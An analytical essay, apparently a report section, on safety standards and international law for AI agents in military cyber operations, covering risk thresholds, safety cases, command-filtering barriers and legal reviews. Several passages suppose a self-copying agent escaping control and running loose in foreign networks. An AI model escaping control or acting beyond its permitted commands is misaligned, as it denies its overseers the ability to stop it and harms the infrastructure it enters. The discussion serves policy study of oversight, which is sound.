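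Without an agreed limit on acceptable risk, a test result can't show whether a system is safe enough. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI developers and AI safety organisations have filled this gap with limits that suit rapid adoption. They contrast this with nuclear power, where the engineer Chauncey Starr and others developed formal risk analysis despite the Cold War arms race with the Soviet Union.

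Starr argued that engineers could estimate how likely an accident was and how many people it would harm, but that society had to decide how much risk to accept, through its representatives and regulators. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, which he considered similar to the risks people normally accept in daily life. Khlaaf and Myers West say that no comparable limit exists for AI, and that technologists are now both estimating the risks and deciding how much risk is acceptable.

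Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse the AI field of "safety revisionism", meaning that it keeps the vocabulary of safety engineering but changes what the terms mean. In older fields, for example, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specified use. They believe that looser versions of such terms let developers appear to meet established standards without doing so. The US military already has a safety standard, MIL-STD-882, which requires engineers to eliminate hazards where possible, minimise the rest and apply set limits on acceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West want AI models to meet thresholds of this kind, as other systems must. They think that lowering the thresholds to stay ahead of China could backfire, because China could exploit the resulting weaknesses.

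Khlaaf and Myers West's account of who is responsible for weakening standards only partly fits the American record. Companies have lobbied for faster adoption, but the defense secretary issued the January 2026 strategy that ranked speed above concerns about "imperfect alignment", and an elected president signed NSPM-11. In the dispute over Claude, the company wanted tighter limits than the government did. Officials can weaken a standard without technologists taking over the decision, though Khlaaf and Myers West could reply that neither document followed the broad public deliberation they have in mind.

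A more practical objection is that general-purpose models can't meet the older standards. Safety engineers usually begin with a system that has a defined job, a limited range of inputs and workings they can inspect. A frontier model can attempt almost any task, and nobody can read its weights as a list of rules. Testing can't easily make up for this. Evaluators would need about 30,000 independent trials without a serious failure to show with 95 percent confidence that an agent causes one in fewer than one operation in 10,000, and the vendor might replace the model before they finished. If the old standard rules out every frontier model, a military that applies it may give up large benefits, including better defence of its own networks.

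States shouldn't lower a safety standard just because an AI system can't meet it. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that established safety principles would make many AI systems unfit for military use. They also reject the idea that an AI system is safe enough if it does as well as an average person, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do.

The two sides are closer if the standard applies to a specified use rather than to the model in general. An agent that only reads network logs can do little harm, so it may easily meet a strict limit on serious failures. For an agent that disconnects computers on the Army's own network, engineers could place ordinary software between the agent and the network to block all but a short list of commands. They could verify that software by traditional methods even though they can't verify the model. An agent that roams through foreign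 networks has no such barrier, so the safety case would have to rest mostly on the model, where the evidence is weakest. If applied honestly, the older standards would allow many defensive uses and rule out most attacks by agents that nobody can supervise.

### Do international rules reach cyber operations?

No treaty specifically limits the use of AI agents in cyber operations. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of states and campaign groups want to regulate or ban lethal autonomous weapons. The main talks, held under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, concern weapons that kill, so an agent that disables a server would normally fall outside them, even if people later died because of the outage.

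Broader statements on military AI could cover cyber agents, but they aren't binding. More than 50 states have endorsed a political declaration that the United States launched in 2023. These states agree to test military AI throughout its life and to keep the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Those safeguards are close to what a cyber agent would need, but nobody inspects whether states apply them, and neither China nor Russia has joined. Separate summits on responsible military AI have also produced voluntary principles. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not. The European Union's AI Act is binding but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

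Existing rules on cyber operations apply whether or not a state uses AI. In 2015 a group of UN experts agreed on voluntary norms, including that states should not intentionally damage other countries' critical infrastructure in breach of international law. The word "intentionally" leaves a gap for AI agents, because a state could say it never meant its agent to enter a power company's network. The experts also agreed that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. This norm might oblige a government to act once it learns that a runaway agent is operating from its computers.

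A legal review could, in principle, stop a deployment. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that acquires a new weapon or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use. China and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but it reviews the legality of its weapons under its own policy. A lawyer reviewing a self-copying agent would have to ask whether it can distinguish military targets from civilian ones, and if nobody knew, the lawyer would have a strong reason to refuse approval. But each state reviews its own weapons and can keep the result secret from rivals. Espionage that causes no damage may not require a review.

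The incident channel that the United States announced with China after the September summit is the measure most directly relevant to an agent that has escaped. Officials would use it after control had failed, and it would not stop either country from deploying an unreliable agent. It might reduce the harm if officials had agreed beforehand what to report and how quickly. But it might also reassure them that they could explain away an accident, which would be a poor reason to accept a less reliable agent.
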